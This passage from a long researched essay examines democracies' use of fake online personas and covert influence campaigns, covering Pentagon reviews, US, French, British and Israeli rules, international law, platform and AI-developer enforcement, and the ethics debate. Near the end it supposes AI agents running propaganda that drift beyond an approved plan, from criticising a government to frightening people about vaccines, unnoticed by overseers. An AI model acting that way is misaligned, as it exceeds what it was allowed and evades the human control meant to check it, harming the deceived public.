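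Section 398 also covers only certain kinds of influence. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post investigation into undisclosed government roles that the Pentagon had given to conservative influencers. They included the retired colonels Rob Maness and Kurt Schlichter, who had active official email addresses. These influencers post under their own names, but their American followers did not know that they held Pentagon roles. Section 398 would apply only if the arrangement were a clandestine psychological operation, which the published evidence does not show.

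### The review that Colin Kahl ordered

A senior defence official told Reuters that complaints about the vaccine posts led the Pentagon to begin an internal review in late 2021, before the 2022 study appeared. The official said the review grew after researchers publicly described some of the same accounts.

In September 2022 Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defence for policy, told every command that conducted psychological operations online to give a full account of its activities by October. The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare* reported that the White House, the State Department and some Pentagon officials had objected to the military's methods. According to DiResta, the concern extended to fake personas that posted true claims, because they too could damage American credibility.

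The Pentagon has not published the review. Its findings are known mainly from two anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. One described the failings of General Dynamics IT and the officers who were supposed to supervise it, and the other, the senior official, described what had changed.

The Pentagon withdrew parts of the secret 2019 order that had let commanders bypass ambassadors, and commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country they want to influence. The new policy also restricts operations aimed at "broad population messaging", such as the posts about vaccines.

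The first change, which removed the need for embassy approval, may be the most important. Three former Pentagon officials told Reuters that this requirement had often hampered commanders who wanted to respond to Beijing quickly. Their complaint is the best available evidence that any American rule had prevented or delayed such operations. Under the earlier rules, the diplomats who opposed the vaccine campaign might have stopped it.

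It isn't clear that ambassadors have regained that power. An officer can work closely with an embassy and still overrule it, and a restriction on broad messaging may have exceptions. The original order, the new policy and the commands' answers to Kahl remain secret, as do any list of the accounts and any record of whether anyone was disciplined. After the rebuke, General Dynamics IT still won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services.

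The review is not known to have stopped any campaign. The vaccine posts had ended by the time it began, and the platforms had removed the Central Command personas before Kahl gave his order. If the senior official's account is accurate, the review did change the rules for later operations.

### Whether the advertising shows that the review worked

The Pentagon-funded news sites that DiResta traced, and their paid advertising, are roughly what one would expect to follow if the review had told commanders to give up personas.

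The sites' reach, however, does not fit the reported policy well. The senior official said that the Pentagon had restricted messages to broad populations, but Entorno Diario's posts had tens of millions of views. Either the restriction applies only to operations that completely hide the American role, or it has large exceptions. The new sites are also less open about their sponsor than their predecessors, which named Central Command.

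The move to advertising is weak evidence that the review worked, because commanders had a simpler reason to change methods. The personas had found almost no audience and platforms kept deleting them, whereas people saw the advertisements and Meta allowed them. The annual reports under section 398 list each programme with its audience and cost. Members of the defence committees, though not the public, could use them to settle the matter by comparing the years before and after Kahl's order.

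### Changes since January 2025

Congress has not openly given the military new powers over online influence since Donald Trump returned to office, and the reporting duties were still in the U.S. Code in August 2025. Most of the visible changes have been to the people and offices involved.

In the Department of War memo *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2 December 2025), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the military to go back to the older name for this work, replacing MISO with PSYOP. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Pentagon.) The memo states that the two terms mean the same thing, so the limits on MISO in existing statutes still apply. Hegseth also ordered a revision of the Pentagon's 2016 instruction on the subject. The memo asks only for consistent wording, but the revision could also change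 the rules.

In March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American embassies to counter hostile propaganda and coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations staff. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* (Satter, 2026) reports that the cable also encouraged diplomats to use Elon Musk's platform, X. The cable asks them to enlist local influencers, academics and community leaders. These would be real people, but their audiences may not learn that the embassy was involved. Lawfare suggested that the approach was meant to make American-funded messages feel local.

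The order to coordinate could give diplomats earlier warning of military plans. It could also make them less likely to object, since an embassy is a poor check on a campaign it shares with the Pentagon. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, takes a calmer view, pointing out that psychological operations troops have supported embassies for decades, including in Colombia. But in 2020 the diplomats were useful critics because they had separate aims and were willing to say no.

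Congress may also find it harder to learn what the military is doing. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025. That October, Hegseth required military staff to go through a central office before dealing with Congress. The law still requires the same briefings, but each step removes a way for lawmakers to find out that a briefing left something out. Cassidy and Swick (2026) argue in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* that Congress has to reassert its control over the Pentagon, though their complaint is about oversight in general, not personas.

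In 2025 the administration dismantled much of the government's capacity to detect other countries' influence campaigns. It disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, closed the State Department office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, and cut back the intelligence agencies' centre for foreign influence. The law on the Pentagon's information adviser still calls for coordination with the Global Engagement Center. The three offices tracked foreign governments and never supervised the American military, so the cuts don't free the Pentagon from any rule. Platforms will probably get fewer government tips about Russian, Iranian and Chinese networks.

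Some of the work of defending elections has passed to the military. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon directs cyber, intelligence agencies to counter foreign election threats*, reported that in September 2026 Hegseth told cyber and intelligence agencies to use "every authorized asset, capability and partnership" to defend American elections. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*, noted that the order came as the government was reducing civilian support for election security. Section 1631 would let the Pentagon answer a Russian campaign with secret messages to Russians, but section 398 would bar it from secretly joining the argument among American voters, even to contradict a Russian lie.

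### French and British doctrine

France published its military doctrine for online influence warfare (*lutte informatique d'influence*) in October 2021, ten months after Facebook removed the personas linked to people in the French military. The doctrine covers detecting and countering hostile campaigns, supporting the military's own communications, gathering intelligence and deceiving an adversary.

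Under France's stated limits, its armed forces may not conduct these operations on French territory and must respect international law. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, added that they would not destabilise a foreign state, for instance by targeting its elections.

The network that Facebook removed in 2020 would have met most of these conditions. It operated abroad, responded to a Russian campaign and endorsed no candidates, though some personas posted claims about Russian interference in the Central African election. The doctrine looks more like a public defence of the same sort of work than a response to the embarrassment of the removal. It permits deception, which includes personas, but Parly's limits don't clearly rule out misleading the public. The persona "Martin Kossipé" misled ordinary readers in Bangui as well as the Russian trolls it was used to pursue.

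Britain gave its public account in April 2023, when the National Cyber Force, which combines staff from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* describes covert operations that affect what adversaries believe and how they behave, for example by weakening their trust in one another or in their information. The force says its operations are accountable, precise and calibrated. A precise operation would more likely send messages to a few chosen people, such as members of a terrorist group, than thousands of posts to a whole population.

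British operations also have outside reviewers. Ministers approve the most sensitive ones. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, examines the use of intrusive powers, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questions the agencies in private. Much of this system developed around surveillance and hacking. A persona that befriends someone to extract information needs authorisation as a covert source, but one that only posts opinions may involve no intrusive power. Ministers and the parliamentary committee might then be mainly responsible for noticing a problem.

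Neither country's rules have visibly prevented or stopped a persona campaign. Twitter named Great Britain as a presumptive origin of the 2022 network, but no British review body is known to have said whether it looked into it.

### Rules for Israeli ministries and contractors

Israel appears to have no public law on when a ministry may use fake personas abroad. The Mossad, unlike the domestic security service, has no statute of its own, and a subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees it in closed sessions. The state comptroller audits ministries, and a freedom of information law covers them but exempts the intelligence agencies.

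The Israeli army's internal rule against aiming influence operations at Israelis did not stop its staff from creating a Telegram channel that did so, though it let the army disown the channel afterwards. In December 2023 Haaretz linked the army to the channel, "72 Virgins – Uncensored", which showed Israelis graphic images of dead Palestinians. The army first denied the connection, then admitted in early 2024 that its staff had run the channel without authorisation.

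Contractors face rules designed for other purposes. Israel licenses exports of weapons, spyware and defence services, but it's unclear whether a firm that runs fake accounts for a politician in Gabon needs a licence. Election law is more relevant. In 2019 the judge in charge of Israel's elections, Hanan Melcer, banned anonymous election advertising online. But IntelEye could argue that its thousand automated accounts were research and that posts both for and against Netanyahu weren't advertising for anybody.

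The most useful public rule for work aimed at Americans is the Foreign Agents Registration Act. It exposed the Israeli government as the client behind the Hanover Institute, though it didn't stop the publication. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. That lowers the risk of prosecution for a company like Stoic that has no intention of registering.

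### Intervention and ruses of war

International law forbids states from intervening in one another's internal affairs, but most propaganda falls outside the ban. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice gave the test that lawyers still use. An intervention is unlawful if it involves coercion and concerns a matter that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy.

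A state is clearly free to choose which vaccine to use. Coercion is harder to show, because the fake Filipino personas tried to persuade people and did not force the government to do anything. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, described coercion more broadly, as depriving a state of its freedom of control over matters it may decide. She was thinking of operations that disrupted elections or medical services. A lie about pork gelatin in a vaccine does not directly disrupt medical services, but it might come close to her description if it made a vaccination programme collapse.

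Another argument, made by Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt in 2020, is that false information about Covid could violate a state's sovereignty if it caused illness or death there. France has said that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, but Britain disagrees. A case against the United States would also require proof that the posts made people ill, and nobody has the data to show that.

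Calls for revolution are easier to condemn because the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations forbids states from inciting activities aimed at violently overthrowing another government. PRISONBREAK began urging Iranians to rise up in January 2025, about five months before the war. If a state ran it, posts encouraging violence were probably unlawful, but an appeal to shout from a balcony is harder to classify.

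Deception is often legal in war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses that mislead an adversary and lists misinformation as an example. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing legal protections, for example by pretending to surrender. Israel, Iran and the United States haven't ratified the protocol, but these basic rules bind them as customary law.

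Lawfare cites a Politico report that the CIA used disinformation in 2026 to distract Iranian forces while the US military rescued an airman stranded in Iran. That is close to a textbook ruse, since it deceived enemy forces to get someone out. The PRISONBREAK posts about Evin Prison, by contrast, told civilians that the area was safe when the bombing was still under way or had ended only minutes earlier. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and an agency that coordinated those posts with the strikes would have trouble showing that it took such care. The rule permitting ruses would not help the agency, because it concerns deception of an adversary.

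No court is known to have ruled on any of the persona campaigns, and none of the governments concerned has said publicly that international law made it cancel one. Philippine senators asked whether the vaccine campaign was illegal, but their government did not take the question to an international court.

### Platforms and AI developers

Private companies have stopped more of the known networks than any government rule has. Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour makes no exception for democracies, and the company has used it against people linked to the French, Philippine, Indian and American armed forces. In each case, Meta removed the personas only after they had been active for months or years.

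The written rule was the same for everyone, but Facebook and Twitter enforced it less strictly against some governments. Both companies made allowances for the Pentagon's accounts at its request, and Facebook was slow to remove the Indian army's accounts and then kept quiet about them. Unlike ordinary spammers, governments can contact a company's lawyers and cite counterterrorism.

AI developers can act before posts appear because they see the prompts used to write them. OpenAI closed Stoic's accounts, which cut off one supplier, but the campaign continued on X. OpenAI's policies banned disinformation and false online engagement, such as fake comments. Those rules stayed in place when the company removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

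Other developers have written exceptions for governments. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it could relax some restrictions to let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence, but would keep its ban on disinformation campaigns. Later that year Meta allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, despite a general ban on military use. Secret contracts could contain different terms from these published policies. No developer is known to have cut off an American agency for running personas.

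The law does little to limit governments' use of fake personas. The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A French army persona with a generated face would therefore probably be exempt.

AI agents would also make the Pentagon's promise of human control harder to keep. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”* (Biddle, 2025) reported that US Special Operations Command wants software that can "influence audiences in real time" because it thinks its own people are too slow. Having an officer approve every reply would bring back the delay that the software is meant to remove, so the officer would probably approve a plan and let the agents write. Congress would receive notice of the same plan under section 398. If the agents then drifted from criticising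 a government to frightening people about a vaccine, nobody could report the change until somebody noticed it. A developer that hosted the model might spot the change in the prompts, but it could not do so if the command was running a downloaded model such as Llama.

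## The dispute over whether democracies should use invented people

American law lets the Pentagon aim secret messaging at foreigners, but whether invented people persuade anyone and whether a democracy ought to use them are separate questions. Writers on the subject often answer one of the three with evidence about another. DiResta and Perrino called on the US military to stop running fake accounts, relying heavily on how few people had noticed the ones that platforms removed in 2022. That argument would no longer hold if AI agents could run personas that people follow and trust, but the moral objection would get stronger because the personas would be deceiving more people.

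### What supporters argue

Officials seldom defend the use of invented people publicly under their own names. Raw Story's *Pentagon demands audit of fake social media accounts used in psychological operations* quotes an anonymous defence official who said that "ceding an entire domain to an adversary would be unwise" but also wanted stronger guardrails. Generals do say openly that the United States is doing badly at information operations. Bryan Fenton, then head of US Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that the military had to improve in this area and gave the wider national security apparatus an "F" (DefenseScoop, 2025).

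Rivals use such methods. Takedown records include Russian, Iranian and Chinese networks, and an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) describes documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese AI propaganda company that has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. This gives democracies a reason to respond, but not necessarily with fakes. In CEPA's *Debating a Stepped-Up Western Information Offensive Against Russia and its Allies*, Thomas Kent, a former president of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, argued that inaction might be more dangerous than a Western offensive. But he listed targeted campaigns, memes and large amounts of advertising as tools, and none of these requires an invented person.

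Another argument for personas is that they can't be arrested, which matters in closed countries, where the government blocks foreign news and may punish people who share it. In Politico's *Waging Psychological War Against Russia* (2022), David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Ivana Stradner proposed getting messages into Russia through VPNs, which can get around blocks, and through Russian surrogates on Russian platforms. Few of the known persona campaigns faced this problem. People in the Philippines and the United States could already read openly American or Israeli sources. Iran fits the argument better because it blocks foreign news, but it also blocks X, so an Iranian who can reach a persona there can probably also reach BBC Persian. Iran can also arrest real people who do what a persona tells them, such as shouting from their balconies, as PRISONBREAK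 told people to do.

Supporters can also point out that deception is a normal part of war. But lawful ruses mislead enemy forces, and most of the personas addressed civilians in countries the sponsor was not at war with.

In *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion*, the philosopher Cécile Fabre (2018) offers a moral argument for foreign electoral interference that doesn't depend on a state of war. In her view, people must respect foreigners' human rights as much as those of compatriots, so the right to vote doesn't include a right to authorise mass violations of other people's rights. Voters who support a candidate with a policy of such violations forfeit their claim to an undisturbed election, much as an attacker forfeits the right not to be harmed in self-defence. A foreign government that interferes to stop the policy therefore doesn't wrong those voters, even if it tampers with the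 vote.

Fabre concludes only that such interference is justified "pro tanto", meaning there is a real reason for it that other reasons may outweigh. One such reason is that disinformation might create enough distrust to wreck democracy. The argument also applies only when the interference would prevent a grave wrong. It might cover interference in Serbia's 2000 election, in which Slobodan Milošević ran after an international tribunal had indicted him for crimes against humanity. It doesn't justify the campaign against China's vaccine, because the Filipinos who read those posts had violated nobody's rights. PRISONBREAK is a closer case, since Fabre also allows outsiders to help people who are trying to remove a government that abuses them. But its operators deceived and endangered the Iranians they would have been helping.

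Finally, a true message may need a messenger people trust. Briant (2022) explains in *Pentagon PSYOP Scandal Demands an Urgent Debate on Propaganda Ethics* that democracies often hide their role because some audiences would doubt the same words from a government outlet. That doubt is real, but the Central Command personas did not overcome it. Gavin Wilde, a former National Security Council official, writes in CyberScoop's *To win the internet, the Pentagon's info ops need more humanity* that the Pentagon's open messaging got "orders of magnitude" more engagement than the personas did. DiResta and Perrino saw only a slight advantage for the open messaging, which is the safer reading, but neither finding suggests that the disguise helped.

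The French network in Africa is probably the most sympathetic case. In *The Case Against Covert Western Propaganda*, Uren (2022) considers the defence that its operators did not target French voters, promoted French policy rather than lies, and may have been responding to a malign Russian operation. Uren rejects this defence, judging the gains too small to justify compromising democratic values. Undercover operators who set out to expose fakes can also easily start making their own. The claim that the network did not promote lies is wrong, because its personas circulated a doctored photograph of supposed Russian mercenaries.

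### What opponents argue

The most practical objection is that a government loses credibility when its invented people are exposed, even if everything it said through them was true. The American Security Project's *The Truth about CVE Messaging* repeats the think tank's 2015 warning that misleading foreigners about the source of information could "discredit the messenger no matter the validity of the information".

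This assumes that governments usually get caught. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian expect this in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), because fact-checkers look for fakes, agencies leak their own successes, and future software may detect fakes that current software misses. The known campaigns can't show whether this is true, because all of them were exposed.

There is even less evidence about how much damage exposure does. No known survey tracked trust in a sponsoring government before and after one of these exposures. In Manila, senators were furious about the vaccine campaign, while ministers avoided a quarrel with Washington. The best precedent is from Pakistan. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) write in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that the United States reportedly used a house-to-house vaccination programme as cover to check whether Osama bin Laden lived in a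 particular compound, and that trust in later health campaigns suffered, as feared. That operation exploited a real health programme, so exposed personas might do less damage.

Exposure can also hurt people who had no part in the deception. Once Iranians know that some of the government's critics online were invented abroad, officials can more easily dismiss the real ones. Byman and co-authors describe a similar problem, the "liar's dividend", in which people caught in wrongdoing claim that the evidence is fake.

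Uren's main objection is that a covert campaign manipulates what people know to serve a state's interests, which denies them the freedom to make their own choices. This objection would apply even if nobody ever discovered the campaign. Foreigners never agreed to be manipulated and can't vote out the government responsible. In the vaccine case, for example, Philippine senators could hold hearings, but they couldn't make the Pentagon answer. Citizens deceived by their own army are only slightly better off, because they can't vote on a campaign they don't know about.

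*How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values* (Brandt, 2021) adds that the French operation put African civilians between two deceptive campaigns and crowded out genuine debate. The first claim is right, but the French posts drew too little response to have crowded out much debate.

Material meant for foreigners can also reach the public at home. *Government Use of Deepfakes* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024) quotes a retired US officer who said it was very hard to keep a deepfake to its intended audience: "You can't control it." Israel's foreign minister, for example, reposted the generated video of Evin Prison. If an Israeli agency made the video, the agency misled its own country's public and perhaps its own government.

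Opponents also worry about the example that democracies set. Nathaniel Gleicher of Facebook said the French and Russian operations ended up "looking sort of the same", and Wilde quotes a warning by Daniel Fried and Alina Polyakova: "We must not become them to fight them." Nothing suggests that Russia or China would stop if democracies did. The argument is more convincing for countries that both sides are courting. A Philippine official who hears an American warning about Chinese fake accounts can now reply that the United States has used them too.

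### Rules short of a ban

Brandt and Uren would rule out all the government persona networks described above. DiResta and Perrino would too, but they leave open whether undisclosed accounts might be justified to infiltrate closed terrorist groups. Other proposals are more permissive.

**Open attribution.** Uren does not object to slanted material if its readers know who produced it. That standard would rule out personas, but its effect on the Pentagon's news sites and the Hanover Institute is less clear, because they disclose their sponsors in notices that few people read. If readers must actually know the source, both fail the standard.

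One possible limit is a requirement that the content be true. A retired general from outside the United States told Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian that a deepfake could be justified if it was based on the truth and prevented something worse. Nakashima reported in *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations* that Pentagon policy discouraged falsehoods, but no specific rule required psychological operations to use truthful information. Such a rule would have excluded the posts about rat poison in vaccines and the doctored police photograph of Sarah Elago. It would have allowed many of the stories that the sham Central Asian newsrooms copied from the BBC and Meduza. Applied strictly, though, it would ban every persona, because a persona misrepresents who is speaking.

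Briant accepts "highly targeted covert operations focused on an enemy", particularly in wartime, but not mass fakery. PRISONBREAK does not meet this standard because it addressed the Iranian public. Among these cases, the private message that a French persona allegedly sent to a Russian troll comes closest to a narrowly targeted deception, but France and Russia were not at war.

Byman, Gao and colleagues say democracies should not use deepfakes to divide allies or polarise societies. The same limit, if applied to personas, would have ruled out Stoic's posts portraying Canadian Muslims as extremists.

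Another option is to ban synthetic people outside armed conflict, though none of these authors proposes exactly this. The ban would have ruled out the Central Command personas with generated faces and IntelEye's AI-run accounts. It would not have covered the vaccine campaign, the Philippine army's Pages or the Kashmir accounts, in which nobody has reported generated people. Those include some of the most dangerous cases, so the ban would miss much of the harm.

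### Seven questions about deepfakes

Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian have published the most detailed criteria. They define deepfakes broadly enough to include text, start from a presumption against using them, and list seven questions that officials should ask. The questions also work for personas, and the table shows how they apply to the vaccine posts and to PRISONBREAK's material about Evin Prison, assuming a government was behind it.

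| Question | Vaccine posts | Evin Prison material |
|---|---|---|
| Will it work, and would honest means do? | Effect unknown; donating vaccines was an honest alternative | No crowd freed the prisoners |
| Who will see it? | Anyone on a public platform | Iranians, foreign journalists and an Israeli minister |
| Could it harm innocent civilians? | Yes, by discouraging vaccination | Yes, by sending people to a bombed site |
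| Is it lawful internationally? | Disputed | Doubtful, given the duty to spare civilians |
| Whom does it portray? | Among others, President Duterte | Mainly a building |
| What is the goal? | Retaliation against China | An uprising |
| Can others trace it? | Facebook did so within months | Researchers suspected Israel but couldn't prove it |

Neither campaign does well on these questions, but there is no set standard that a campaign must meet. Officials who want to go ahead can usually find a favourable answer to some of them.

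The authors tested their thinking by asking six senior people from government, the armed forces, industry and a think tank about five invented scenarios. In one, a drug company makes false designs for hackers to steal. All but one of the interviewees were enthusiastic, since the fake would deceive only thieves. In another, a government calms the stock market with a fake video of a company's critic. The interviewees all opposed lying to the public on behalf of a private firm. A former White House lawyer advised against using any deepfake that "lots of eyeballs" would see. That rule would exclude nearly every persona in the record, because their operators wanted as many people as possible to see them.

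The interviewees were more willing to answer an enemy's deepfakes with deepfakes. A corporate leader favoured a policy of no first use but thought it "OK to respond in kind". Byman, Gao and colleagues had advised against responding in kind a year earlier, because open societies have more to lose when false information is widespread. The vaccine campaign supports their view, since Chinese operatives had reportedly used fake accounts against the United States first, and a rule that allowed replies in kind could have been used to justify the Pentagon's personas.

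Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian want a White House commission to ask the seven questions, with members from the defence, justice, state and treasury departments and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and perhaps a security-cleared member from civil society. At least initially, the president would have to approve each use. The model, set out in the 2023 paper, is the process American agencies use to decide whether to report a newly discovered software flaw to its maker or keep it secret for their own use. In May 2024 the three imagined a health specialist warning the commission that a leaked deepfake could weaken the government's appeals for vaccination. Five weeks later, Reuters revealed the campaign against China's vaccine.

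A commission like this might have stopped that campaign, because the diplomats who objected would have had a formal say and commanders would have needed the president's approval. But Donald Trump had already authorised the CIA's covert campaign against China's government and might have approved this one too. The commission might also never have seen the plan, since there is no evidence that the campaign involved deepfakes. To include such campaigns, the rule would have to cover invented people however their operators make them.

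None of these authors suggests making governments disclose their personas after a fixed time. Such a rule would not have prohibited any of the campaigns, and with a ten-year delay, platforms or journalists would have exposed nearly all of them first. But it would answer questions that exposure has mostly left open, such as which unit ran the accounts and who approved them. Officials might also reject more plans if they knew their names would eventually become public.
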